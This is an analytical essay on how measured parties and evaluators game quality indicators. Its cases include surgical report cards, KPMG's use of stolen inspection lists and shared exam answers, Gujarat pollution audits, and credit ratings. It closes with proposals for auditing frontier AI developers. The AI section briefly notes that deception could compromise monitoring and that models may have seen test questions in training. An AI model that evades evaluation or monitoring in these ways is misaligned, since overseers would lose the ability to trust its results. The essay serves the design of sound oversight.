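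Bypass surgery in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues measured illness by patients' hospital costs in the year before surgery. Among bypass patients, these costs fell by 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states, with no such fall among heart attack patients in general. Heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but all the extra operations went to those who were less ill.

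The sicker heart attack patients did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points. Deaths in this group rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by about 4 per cent. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

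They then repeated the analysis using only patients who had received a bypass, as earlier researchers had done. In this group, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point, close to the improvement earlier studies had reported. The report cards therefore look like a failure among the people who might have needed surgery, even though they look like a success among those who had it.

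Turning patients away is sometimes right. A mediocre surgeon should refuse a difficult case if a better surgeon will take it, and an audit firm should decline a client it lacks the expertise to audit. There was some evidence that patients in New York and Pennsylvania were better matched to surgeons, because teaching hospitals there treated a growing share of the sickest. But the benefits of better matching did not make up for the delays and the operations that sick patients missed.

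Only two states had these report cards, so anything else that changed heart care there in the early 1990s could distort the study's comparison. When Dranove and colleagues compared them with only three neighbouring states, the increase in spending was no longer significant, although the estimated harm to sicker patients remained. The data also end at most four years after the first report cards, which is too soon to know whether weak surgeons would eventually have improved or left.

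Later evidence has not settled the disagreement. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that systematic reviews find mostly positive effects of public reporting and perhaps lower mortality, but that the studies differ too much for a confident conclusion. It adds that most of the evidence concerns patients who had cardiac procedures. Dranove and colleagues' data also showed an improvement in that group, so the positive findings do not rule out harm to patients who never had a procedure.

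In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons admitted that, because of report cards, they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a more careful question put to surgeons in New York about two equally high-risk patients. One needed bypass surgery and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, an operation whose results the state did not publish. Two-thirds said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Because the risk was the same, their answers probably reflect the reporting and not ordinary caution, though they show only what surgeons say they would do.

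### KPMG and the inspection lists

The evidence on how auditors respond to indicators comes mostly from enforcement cases, because nobody has records of every audit that are as detailed as Chicago's test answers. The best-known case involves inspection results.

PCAOB inspectors had found serious deficiencies in a high proportion of KPMG's audits, and the firm wanted better results. It hired a PCAOB associate director who had worked on the team inspecting KPMG, according to *KPMG Pays $50 Million to Settle PCAOB Case with SEC* on the law blog SEC Actions. Accounting Today's *SEC charges former KPMG and PCAOB officials with 'stealing' inspection exam* reports that the SEC's co-director of enforcement alleged KPMG hired from the regulator as part of a strategy to improve its inspection results.

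Senior people at KPMG then obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), they ran a programme to review and revise the working papers of certain audits before the inspectors arrived, so that the inspectors would find fewer deficiencies. KPMG had already issued its reports on these audits. The scheme came to light in 2017, after a KPMG partner who had learned of a coming inspection reported the leak inside the firm.

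In January 2018 the SEC charged six former KPMG and PCAOB staff, and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges against the same six. KPMG admitted the facts in 2019 and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on training exams. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics and integrity controls.

Aobdia and Petacchi found that audit teams also put in extra effort when they expect an internal review, but those teams do the work during the audit, when it may still uncover a mistake. KPMG made its revisions to improve the files, after investors already had the auditor's opinion, so the revisions could at best have exposed an error late.

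The scheme could have distorted the indicator substantially, though the SEC's announcement gives no figure for how far it changed KPMG's results. As a hypothetical example, suppose inspectors choose 50 audits, of which 20 have deficient files, and the firm repairs half of those files in advance. The published deficiency rate would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, but the several hundred audits that nobody planned to inspect would be no better than before.

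### Sharing answers to training tests

Some KPMG auditors gamed their training exams just as directly. In August 2017 the SEC ordered the firm's auditors to complete at least 12 hours of training, some of it on fraud, to settle charges that KPMG had failed to audit an oil and gas company properly. Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019) reports that staff who had passed the exams sent their answers to colleagues, and that partners in charge of audits exchanged answers with other partners and with their own subordinates.

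Some employees lowered the pass mark by changing a number in the link to the exam. The SEC found that people sometimes passed with less than 25 per cent of the answers correct. The firm would still have appeared to be complying with the order to anyone who counted training hours or passes.

According to Brasseur, KPMG told the SEC about the cheating in late 2018, while it was still deciding how to deal with the stolen lists. The SEC later issued orders against three former audit partners. One of them had asked a colleague for help with a required exam in October 2018, and the colleague had texted him pictures of the questions and answers.

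Regulators have also fined other audit firms for cheating. In 2022 the SEC fined EY $100 million because its auditors cheated on exams, including the ethics exam for accounting licences, and the firm withheld evidence of the cheating from investigators. The PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million in 2024 after hundreds of staff shared answers. In 2025 it fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a combined $8.5 million for similar conduct.

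The 28 indicators that the PCAOB proposed in 2015 included inspection results, training hours and technical competence, although the Board did not know how to test technical competence. These cases are a good argument against relying on a compulsory online exam, which would have been one obvious way to test it. Most people at such firms are busy and must pass the exam to keep working, and many colleagues get the same questions.

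The fines are a poor guide to how common the practice was. Regulators learned of cases when a firm reported itself or when they decided to investigate, and some of the fines were partly for misleading regulators. The cases involve four large networks, so it is hard to blame one firm's culture, but nobody gave a random sample of auditors a new exam, as Chicago did with its pupils.

### Hours that auditors do not record

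Auditors also leave hours off their timesheets. They have admitted this in surveys since the 1970s, usually explaining that they had exceeded the time budgeted for a task. An employee who records the full time may look slow, and the manager may have to explain why the audit made less money than planned. Because respondents are admitting to something their employers forbid, the surveys are more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it, and they are less useful for estimating how many hours go unrecorded.

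Even modest under-recording can mislead, because the missing hours are spread unevenly across staff. In the audit from the PCAOB's staffing leverage calculation, partners worked 200 hours and everyone else worked 3,800. If 400 of the junior hours are unpaid overtime that goes unrecorded, the ratio falls from 19 junior hours per partner hour to 17, and the partners appear to supervise more closely than they do.

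The workload indicator has the same fault, but worse. It is meant to identify overworked managers, but a manager who works 60 hours a week and records 50 looks less overworked than an honest colleague who works and records 55. Teams under the most pressure have the strongest reason to under-record their hours, so the indicator may be least accurate where it is most needed. Three of the eight metrics in the PCAOB's withdrawn 2024 rule depended directly on recorded working hours: partner and manager involvement, workload, and the split of hours before and after the year-end.

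Setting new targets from past results can make the problem worse over time. Bevan and Hood describe how Soviet factory managers avoided beating their targets by much, because planners based the next year's target on the current year's output. Audit staff who hide an overrun make the budget look achievable. If their managers base the next budget on the recorded hours, the team has to hide its overrun again.

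Under-recording happens even when no regulator sets a target. Managers wanted low hours for the sake of profit long before anyone proposed publishing them as quality indicators. If a regulator published the figures, they would already contain this distortion, and publication might add a second one in the opposite direction, because firms would then want to show plenty of senior time on each audit.

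### Four kinds of gaming

These cases fall into four types, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

| Type | Examples | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False data | Ambulance times moved below eight minutes; altered answer sheets; unrecorded hours | The original records or an independent second measurement |
| Effort moved to what is counted | Follow-up eye appointments delayed in favour of new patients; extra staff during the measurement period | Results for uncounted work and at other times |
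| Selection of easy cases | Surgeons declining very ill patients; pupils moved to special education | Results for everyone who could have been included |
| Advance knowledge of the test | Stolen inspection lists; shared exam answers | Cases or questions that nobody could have prepared for |

A scheme can belong to more than one type. KPMG used advance knowledge to decide which files to alter. The hospitals that cancelled operations shifted their effort, but they also relied on knowing when the department would measure them.

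False data is probably the easiest type of gaming to prove, since there is a true value to compare it with. It is also the easiest to condemn. Moving effort and selecting cases are much harder to punish, because each decision may have an honest explanation. A surgeon can always say that a particular patient was too frail, and a hospital that new patients needed the appointments more. In the examples here, these two types caused the documented harm to patients, while the false ambulance times mostly hid existing harm.

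Estimating how often gaming happens requires complete records. Jacob and Levitt could estimate that 4 to 5 per cent of classes cheated because they had data on honest classes too. Enforcement cases lack that comparison, so the KPMG files don't show what share of inspected audits other firms have quietly tidied. But investigators found the altered link that set an exam's pass mark by reading messages and questioning people, and no statistical analysis of deficiency rates would have revealed it. A regulator needs that kind of detail to design a test that is harder to cheat on.

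Whether a target did more good than harm is harder to establish than either, because that requires a measure of quality that the people under pressure cannot influence. Data on heart attack patients provided such a measure for bypass surgery, and patient surveys partly did so for emergency departments. For auditing, the nearest equivalent would be the error rate in a random sample of listed companies' accounts, checked by someone other than the auditor. The sample would be drawn from all listed companies, including those that audit firms had turned away.

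## Experiments and records on checking the evaluators

The best evidence on how to get honest reports from evaluators comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. In 2009 and 2010, economists and the state's pollution regulator gave about half of the factories in a large sample a new kind of audit, in which the auditor no longer depended on the factory for work and a second team re-measured some of the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared the new audits with the existing kind and then measured whether the factories polluted less (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

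### How Gujarat's audits worked

Since 1996 a court order has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of waste water and boiler smoke, and sent their report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The written rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could strike off an auditor who filed an inaccurate report. These audits would have raised few concerns if judged by the auditors' qualifications and workload.

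The price of an audit was a better clue to its quality. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably inventing some of their readings. Fees are usually a poor guide to audit quality, but a fee well below the cost of the work is a bad sign. The Board thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

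### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
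- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of readings without notice. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the auditor. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

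Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants in Gujarat that were under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust in boiler smoke, which is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where the back-checks found only 19 per cent. Some very clean plants also got a reading just under the limit, presumably because the auditor had not measured anything. Response times from English ambulance trusts clustered in a similar way just under eight minutes.

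Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 28.8 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23.4 percentage points, to about 5 per cent. False compliance disappeared for air pollutants but remained at about 11 per cent of readings for water.

The result also holds within individual firms, so it can't be explained by better auditors joining the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems over both years, readings under the new one were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The same firm, with the same training and experience, reported much more honestly at one plant than at another. An indicator that describes only the firm would not have shown this difference.

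The researchers measured pollution at the plants about six months after the last audits and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because other samples from those plants were also very dirty.

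The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These were also the plants the Board was most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits apparently changed a plant's behaviour only when the plant expected the Board to act on them.

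### Why no single change gets the credit

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the comparison measures only their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test each change separately. Testing every combination would have divided the plants into 16 groups of about 30.

Some of the parts also make little sense alone. If a central fund pays the fee but the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no back-checks can pocket the extra money. Random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to pay for sampling. Because the parts depend on one another, the benefit may not divide into a fixed share for each.

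Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. The pollution that auditors reported in the new system then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but the auditors also learned then how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings, which might have made them more careful even without a bonus.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have found ways to collude with the people checking them. India has since adopted national rules that, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, provide for assigning auditors at random. The Gujarat results are encouraging for such a policy, but they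 do not show that random assignment works without the reform's other changes.

### What a back-check measures

Training hours and restatements are indirect evidence of an evaluator's quality. A back-check is more direct, because the difference between its result and the evaluator's is an estimate of the evaluator's error.

The invented example below has 20 smoke readings by one auditor, with a limit of 150.

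| Number of readings | Auditor | Back-check | Error in each | Auditor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 130 | 125 | +5 | Correct pass |
| 6 | 140 | 200 | −60 | False pass |
| 4 | 190 | 200 | −10 | Correct fail |
| 1 | 160 | 145 | +15 | False fail |

average error = (45 − 360 − 40 + 15) ÷ 20 = −17

The auditor understates pollution by 17 units on average, and 6 of the 20 readings, or 30 per cent, are false passes. The regulator may care more about the ten readings that were really over the limit. The auditor reported four of them, so its quality by DeAngelo's definition is 0.4. For someone who relies on a pass from this auditor, the relevant figure is 40 per cent, because 6 of its 15 passes were false.

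The average error can hide false passes. If the auditor had reported 275 instead of 190 for the four plants that failed, its average error would be zero, but six dirty plants would still have passed. The accuracy formula in Gujarat also averaged positive and negative differences. That was reasonable where nearly all the errors favoured the plant, but an auditor who understood the formula could have overstated pollution at some plants to offset understating it at others.

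Back-checks also have errors, and a plant's pollution can change in ten days, so even an honest auditor will have some false passes and about as many false fails. Here there are six false passes and one false fail. If chance alone decided the direction of each mistake, at least six of the seven would favour the plant about 6 per cent of the time, so the imbalance is suspicious but hardly proof of dishonesty. Duflo and colleagues' figure of 28.8 per cent allows for such noise because it is the share of readings that auditors passed minus the share that back-checks passed. The same calculation here gives 75 − 50 = 25 per cent.

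Twenty readings are also too few to estimate the rate of false passes precisely, and the rough 95 per cent interval runs from 10 to 50 per cent. Back-checks work best for evaluators who make many similar measurements. A firm that does three large evaluations a year may never make enough of them for a reliable score.

### Customers who want to pass

In New York State, private garages test cars for faults that raise emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete for customers by charging less, but they can by passing more cars. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. About 93 per cent of tests ended in a pass. After adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, they found that each extra competing garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage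 points, or a little over one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

The effect is small, and garages were not assigned to neighbourhoods at random, so cars might simply be in better condition in places with many garages. But Bennett and colleagues report three results that this would not easily explain together. They found no effect at stations that have no customers to lose because they test only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities. They found little effect on cars from 2001 onwards, for which stricter rules made it harder to pass a car by erasing its stored fault codes. They also found no effect for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

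Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year. The test brought in only $11 or $27, depending on the area, while servicing and repairing one popular model could cost over $2,200 a year. A garage that failed a regular customer's car therefore risked losing much more than the test fee. If the state had ranked stations by how many customers came back, it would have rewarded some of them for being lenient.

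### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings, but the large agencies now mostly charge the borrower that issues the bond. Moody's made this change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used Moody's ratings as a benchmark and found that S&P's were lower while investors paid S&P, then rose to the same level after it began charging issuers.

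The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating, where the conflict of interest was probably greater. This is good evidence that payment affected S&P's ratings, but it does not prove that the new ratings were less accurate, because S&P might have been too strict before.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as competition from a third agency, Fitch, increased, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. But Fitch did not gain business at random, and something else about the industries where it grew may have affected the ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the relationship with this problem in mind and considered the rival view that concern for their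 reputations keeps agencies from inflating ratings.

Making investors pay again would not necessarily solve the problem. Some investors want risky, high-yield bonds, and regulations make these bonds cheaper to hold if they have good ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that an agency paid by investors tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. An evaluator may therefore try to please whoever pays it, even when the evaluation is supposed to protect that party.

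These results are a strong argument against using market share, contract renewals or client satisfaction to measure an evaluator's quality. A client may come back because the evaluator is competent and quick or because it overlooks problems, and the renewal rate does not show which. Clients do not always prefer leniency, and Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. But because high values on these measures can reflect either good or bad work, the measures are useless for ranking evaluators. They may still help a regulator decide which evaluators to examine, such as an auditor that is winning clients quickly and almost never fails anyone.

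### Samples with a known answer

In a back-check, the second measurer does not know the right answer either. Proficiency testing removes this uncertainty. An organiser prepares samples whose content it knows, such as water with 50 micrograms of lead per litre, and sends them to many laboratories to analyse. It then scores each result:

score = (laboratory's result − known value) ÷ allowed standard deviation

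If the assigned value is 50 and the allowed standard deviation is 5, a result of 44 scores −1.2 and a result of 66 scores 3.2. By a common convention, scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory, and scores above 3 or below −3 are unsatisfactory. One batch of samples can test many laboratories on the same problem, which keeps the cost down and makes their scores comparable.

The weakness is that a laboratory usually knows which sample is the test, so it can give that sample to its best analyst or measure it several times. If the random error in a single measurement has a standard deviation of 10, the error in the average of four measurements has a standard deviation of 5. Customers whose samples are measured once by a busy junior analyst will get less accurate results than the laboratory's score suggests.

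A sample the laboratory recognises as a test therefore checks whether it can find a problem, the first part of DeAngelo's definition. It provides little evidence of how carefully the laboratory works on other days or whether it reports bad news to a paying client. Gujarat's auditors might well have passed such a test, because they failed by often skipping the measurement.

The remedy is to disguise the sample as ordinary work. The healthy patient who visited 180 Swiss dentists was one such sample. Regulators also run covert checks on stations that test cars. Bennett and colleagues report that such checks in Salt Lake City in 2001 caught nearly 10 per cent of stations openly testing one car in place of another. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and covert audits in 2010. These audits and customers' complaints led the state to revoke the licences of 66 stations and suspend those of 109.

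Disguising test samples is expensive because each one needs a believable customer and a plausible history. The disguise also stops working if people learn to spot the fakes. Volkswagen exploited the same weakness, though it was the party being evaluated rather than the evaluator. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how the company's cars contained devices that detected when a test was probably under way and made the car behave differently.

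### Making checks hard to game

Random selection makes it risky to cheat on any single measurement. If each reading has an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 11 per cent chance of escaping every check. If the chance is 5 per cent per reading, the chance of escaping rises to 60 per cent. Random selection also gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but many checks go to cases where nobody had much reason to cheat. The list of selected cases also has to stay secret, as KPMG's use of stolen inspection lists showed.

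Unannounced inspections prevent special preparation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during periods when inspections took place. But it also cites research on nursing homes suggesting that announced visits may be better for finding organisational problems. An inspector who wants to question managers and read their records needs the managers to be there.

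Surprise back-checks can also make an honest auditor look dishonest. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor would come, so a plant could run its filters properly that day and switch them off afterwards. The auditor would correctly record a low reading, and the back-check would later find a high one. This problem would be smaller if auditors also came unannounced.

The second measurer should gain nothing from confirming or contradicting the first. Engineering colleges suited this role because they had the equipment but did not compete for the plants' business. A rival audit firm might exaggerate mistakes to win clients, or overlook them in the hope of similar treatment later. Familiarity can also make evaluators lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were easier on sites they had inspected before. Even an independent measurer will miss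 an error caused by a method that both measurers use.

Consequences for error give evaluators a reason to be accurate, but their effects depend on how they are designed. Gujarat ranked auditors against one another to set their bonuses, so a quarter of them would always earn the lowest fee, even if they all became accurate. Paying the bonus to every auditor who stays below a fixed error rate would avoid this. If the regulator punishes only false passes, auditors may fail plants that are close to the limit to protect themselves. If each auditor gets only a few back-checks, some honest auditors will lose money through bad luck.

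Random assignment of evaluators has drawbacks too. A new auditor may need months to learn a complicated company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for such companies. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on compulsory rotation as mixed. One study found more restatements in the two years after a new partner took over an audit, which suggests that new partners find old mistakes.

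In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to encourage AI evaluators to develop better tests. He also expects evaluators that compete for clients to offer the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Paying evaluators for accuracy could restore some of the incentive to do good work. It would encourage innovation less, because an evaluator with a better method might lose money when its correct results differ from those of a back-check that uses the old method.

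### When there is no agreed answer

All these checks are easiest when there is a true value to find, such as the amount of soot in a chimney. A credit rating is closer to a probability. If an agency expects 2 per cent of similar bonds to default and one of them does, the rating was not necessarily wrong. Judging the agency's accuracy takes many bonds. Out of 1,000 bonds with that rating, about 20 should default, and 60 defaults would be strong evidence that the agency was too generous. By the time enough bonds have defaulted to show this, investors may have relied on the agency's ratings for years.

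Some findings can't be checked against a known correct answer. Two competent auditors may disagree about what a half-empty factory is worth, and later events may not prove either of them right. Having a second auditor repeat the valuation therefore measures reliability, meaning how closely auditors agree, rather than accuracy. If they often disagree, investors should not put much trust in a single auditor's figure. Agreement is weaker evidence in favor of trusting it, because auditors with the same training may make the same mistake.

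It helps to separate the parts of such an evaluation that have right answers from the parts that need judgement. A second auditor can check whether the first visited the factory, used the correct rent and added up the figures properly, and errors in these can count against the first auditor. For the valuation itself, which is a judgement, several experts could work separately and publish the range of their answers. This costs more than one opinion and would probably be worth paying for only where the judgement decides the result. Anyone who repeats an AI evaluation can likewise separate the test scores, which can be measured again, from the conclusion about risk, which is a judgement.

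## Standards, laws and proposals for judging AI evaluators

The main standards and laws for AI evaluators date from 2025 and 2026, and most of their authors evaluate, develop or govern AI. Many of their criteria for evaluators are things that an outsider could count, such as weeks of access to a system or items disclosed in a report. Fewer help determine whether an evaluator's conclusions are right.

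### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want regular audits of frontier AI companies, meaning those whose systems are at or near the state of the art. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how deeply the auditor looked and how much it took on trust. The level is separate from the verdict, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

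| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through the company's software interface, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems in more depth, testing logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
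| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident computing records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

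A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The AAL-2 conclusion is more useful to an outsider because it depends less on the company's own claims.

An assessor could check much of this, including how many weeks the audit lasted, how many people the auditor interviewed and whether it could test the system with the safeguards switched off. Whether the auditor used those weeks well is a matter of judgement, so a careless AAL-2 audit could be worth less than a careful AAL-1 audit. It would also be easy for auditors to claim a level without properly meeting it once an insurer or government required one. For example, an auditor could interview one person in each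 department and claim to have covered the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call their levels preliminary sketches and want more rigorous definitions.

An accurate audit of one system can also mislead readers about the company as a whole. The auditor may examine a well-controlled public chatbot but never see an internal tool with far broader permissions, or the developer may loosen a safety filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, and want their conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change.

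One possible indicator is the share of a company's systems that the auditor examined. Calculating that share requires a complete list of the systems, and below AAL-3 the auditor has to rely largely on the company for the list.

### Scoring the auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend public reports on the audit market at least every quarter, to put pressure on auditors before any law does. They suggest rubrics for how much auditing capacity exists, whether reports are detailed enough for someone with similar access to repeat the work, whether assessments meet a standard called AEF-1, and whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

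Capacity is useful for planning, since a government that requires more audits than qualified people can do will get bad ones, but it doesn't measure quality. Whether a report gives enough detail to reproduce the work is closer to a measure of quality. An assessor could check that the report includes the model version, the test questions and the settings, but only an attempt to repeat the work would show whether anything important was missing.

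Agreement between auditors sounds like the most rigorous of the four, but it is easy to misread. Suppose two auditors each examine the same 100 safety claims and each accept 90 of them. If they made their choices at random, they would still agree on about 82 per cent:

chance agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If they actually agree on 88 per cent, they have achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance:

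(0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Statisticians call this corrected figure Cohen's kappa. It would be a better indicator than the raw percentage, because auditors who accept every claim always agree with one another, but it still measures only reliability. I would include some claims that the assessor knows to be false, so that auditors could not score well by accepting everything.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Governments would give final approval to its standards. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on its board, which would make it harder for either industry to control the body.

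One inspection method they suggest is re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with equivalent access. At their estimated prices, repeating one AAL-1 audit in ten would add $30,000 to $60,000 to the average cost of an audit, which seems affordable. Access is the practical difficulty, because the developer would have to let in a second team and keep the old version of the system running for it, perhaps months after replacing it for customers.

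Brundage and colleagues leave it to future policy research to find indicators that are hard to game. They cite Goodhart's law as a risk, and add that official standards take years to update while AI can change within months. They propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change. This makes it harder to satisfy a standard by rote, but it also makes auditors harder to compare, because they may all use different methods. They acknowledge that a standard that is too flexible lets companies shop around for a favourable opinion.

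Several of the people behind these proposals might gain from them. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. His co-authors, who do not all endorse every claim, include staff of an insurance company, the product-testing firm UL Solutions, and the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. More compulsory audits would probably mean more work for some of these organisations, although an auditor of auditors would also open their work to more criticism.

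### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AEF-1 standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's invitation to the public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations that work in the public interest. One member, the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio, explains in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* how it applies the standard's main requirements. Outsiders can check most of these requirements only in part.

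| Requirement | What SecureBio does | What an outsider could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough access and resources | Asks for versions without safety filters and reports which versions it received | Versions tested and length of access | Whether this was enough |
| Few conflicts of interest | Discloses its funding and accepts none that depends on results | Contracts and accounts | Whether hope of future work affected the report |
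| Control over the analysis | Chooses its methods and writes its own public report | Contract terms | Whether anyone applied informal pressure |
| Transparent methods and results | Lists the tests, tools, settings and results | Presence of each item | Whether the tests suited the question |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and trade secrets, but no developer may remove unfavourable results | Whether the report mentions redactions | Whether they change the conclusion |

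Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information. This is reasonable, but it also lets them complain about other things. An oversight body could compare the draft with the published report, much as an audit committee can ask to see a draft inspection report.

SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private and compares a model's results on these with its results on questions others have seen. If a model answered 80 per cent of the shared questions correctly but only 60 per cent of equally difficult private ones, it would probably have encountered the shared questions in training. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds mistakes in its reports, but the number of corrections would be as ambiguous an indicator as the findings of an audit firm's own reviews.

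*Audit Cards (2025)* lists six kinds of context that a report should give: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covers, its methods, the auditor's access, the integrity of the process, and how the evaluation was reviewed. Most existing reports left out important items, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. Counting the disclosed items would therefore separate good reports from bad ones today. It would soon stop doing so if customers started to use the count, because adding a paragraph about funding takes almost no effort.

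Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent. There may not be enough frontier companies for this, so Brundage and colleagues think a higher limit might be necessary. An evaluator could also meet the limit by taking on clients other than frontier companies, but this might distract its best people from the most difficult systems.

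Independence becomes more urgent as evaluators work more closely with developers. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" independent evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI (2026)* recommends that a contract for such work cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluator. Developers may reasonably restrict offsite copies of evaluators' notes, but too much control over them could undermine the evaluators' independence.

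It also suggests rotating evaluators. This conflicts with the AAL framework, where the lead auditor at the third level stays for several years to understand the company. The length of an evaluator's relationship with a client is therefore an ambiguous indicator for AI evaluations, as it was for the PCAOB.

### Advice from governments and developers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* in 2026. The document covers automated tests but leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), tests of AI agents, and the interpretation of results. Evaluators depend most on judgement in the three omitted areas, so the document is likely to be more useful for checking how someone ran a test than what they concluded from it.

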